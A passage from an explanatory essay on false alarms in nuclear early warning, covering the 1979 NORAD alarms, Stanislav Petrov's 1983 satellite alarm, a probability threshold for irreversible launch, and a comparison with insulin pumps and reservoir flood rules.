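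In both cases, the errors arose in computers and communications equipment between the sensors and the people reading the screens, not in the sensors themselves. Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree gives little protection if the evidence of agreement comes through one faulty machine. Confirmation has to be independent at every step from the event to the person who decides. In 1979, the simulated attack could have appeared on the screens as a detection by both kinds of sensor. Officers resolved the alarms by bypassing the shared equipment and asking the sensor sites directly.

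Goldwater and Hart also counted less dramatic warnings. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, to assess whether a possible threat to North America was real. None of the threats turned out to be an attack. Attacks are so rare that any single warning is very probably false.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Soviet radars could not yet have seen missiles launched from there, so Petrov had to judge the warning without them. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the night, drawing on interviews with Petrov.

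Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. The radars later detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov first argued from the base rate and the small size of the supposed attack, not from new evidence. His argument was sound that night, but it would not have helped with the false alarm of November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack that a real enemy might launch.

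Petrov's job was to report to superiors, who would have decided what to do and might have waited for radar data. He could not launch missiles himself, and much of what we know about his reasoning comes from his own account, given years later. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war. The incident does show that one persistent cause can make a single kind of sensor falsely report several launches in a row.

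### Minutes against an irreversible launch

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile or destroy it remotely after launch. The case for launching before an attack is confirmed is that the attack might destroy land-based missiles in their silos. Launching them would not stop the incoming warheads, so acting early prevents much less of the harm than moving stock out of a warehouse before a flood.

Let L be the loss from having those missiles destroyed and M the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Suppose, generously, that launching in time avoids all of L and does no further harm if the attack is real. With p as the probability that the attack is real, launching is better than holding back only if

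p·L > (1 − p)·M, so p > M / (M + L)

If M is 100 times L, the warning has to be more than 99% certain. If M is 1,000 times L, the threshold is 99.9%. A country whose submarines can survive an attack loses less by waiting, because it can still retaliate. This lowers L and raises the threshold further.

Waiting for confirmation can leave too little time to respond, however. If radar confirms an attack 15 minutes before impact, leaders have only those minutes to understand the warning, decide and transmit an order. With a missile from a nearby submarine, there may be no time left after the second sensor reports. A commander who insisted on launching before impact would then have to act on weaker evidence. Being able to retaliate after absorbing the attack removes the need to do so, and therefore does more for safety than a slightly faster sensor.

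The American crews in 1979 and 1980 could take steps short of launching, such as starting a bomber's engines or getting a command aircraft into the air. Like packing the warehouse stock into crates, these steps keep options open, and crews can reverse them within hours. They are riskier when an adversary can see them, because preparations to survive an attack can look like preparations to make one and feed the reciprocal fear described earlier.

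### The same half hour, opposite rules

| | Insulin pump | Lake Mendocino | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Glucose will fall too low | River flow into the lake | Missiles will strike |
| Time ahead | About 30 minutes | Five days | 30 minutes or less |
| Confirmation | None required before stopping | Later forecasts and the measured water level | A second kind of sensor |
| Action | Stop insulin | Hold extra water | Launch missiles |
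| Can people undo it? | Mostly, within hours | Yes, if they can release the water in time | No |

An insulin pump acts on one sensor, while a missile commander looks for two. Both may have about 30 minutes of warning, so the difference seems to come from the consequences of a false alarm rather than the time available. A pump that stops insulin needlessly may leave someone with high glucose in the morning, whereas a needless launch could start a nuclear war.

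The pump's design and the reservoir rules let people benefit from an unconfirmed forecast while limiting the loss, if it is wrong, to two hours of insulin or 11,650 acre-feet of flood space. These limits work even when nobody knows how reliable the forecast is. Nuclear commanders have no equally safe small version of a launch, so they depend entirely on confirming the warning and checking that the confirming evidence did not pass through the same faulty equipment.
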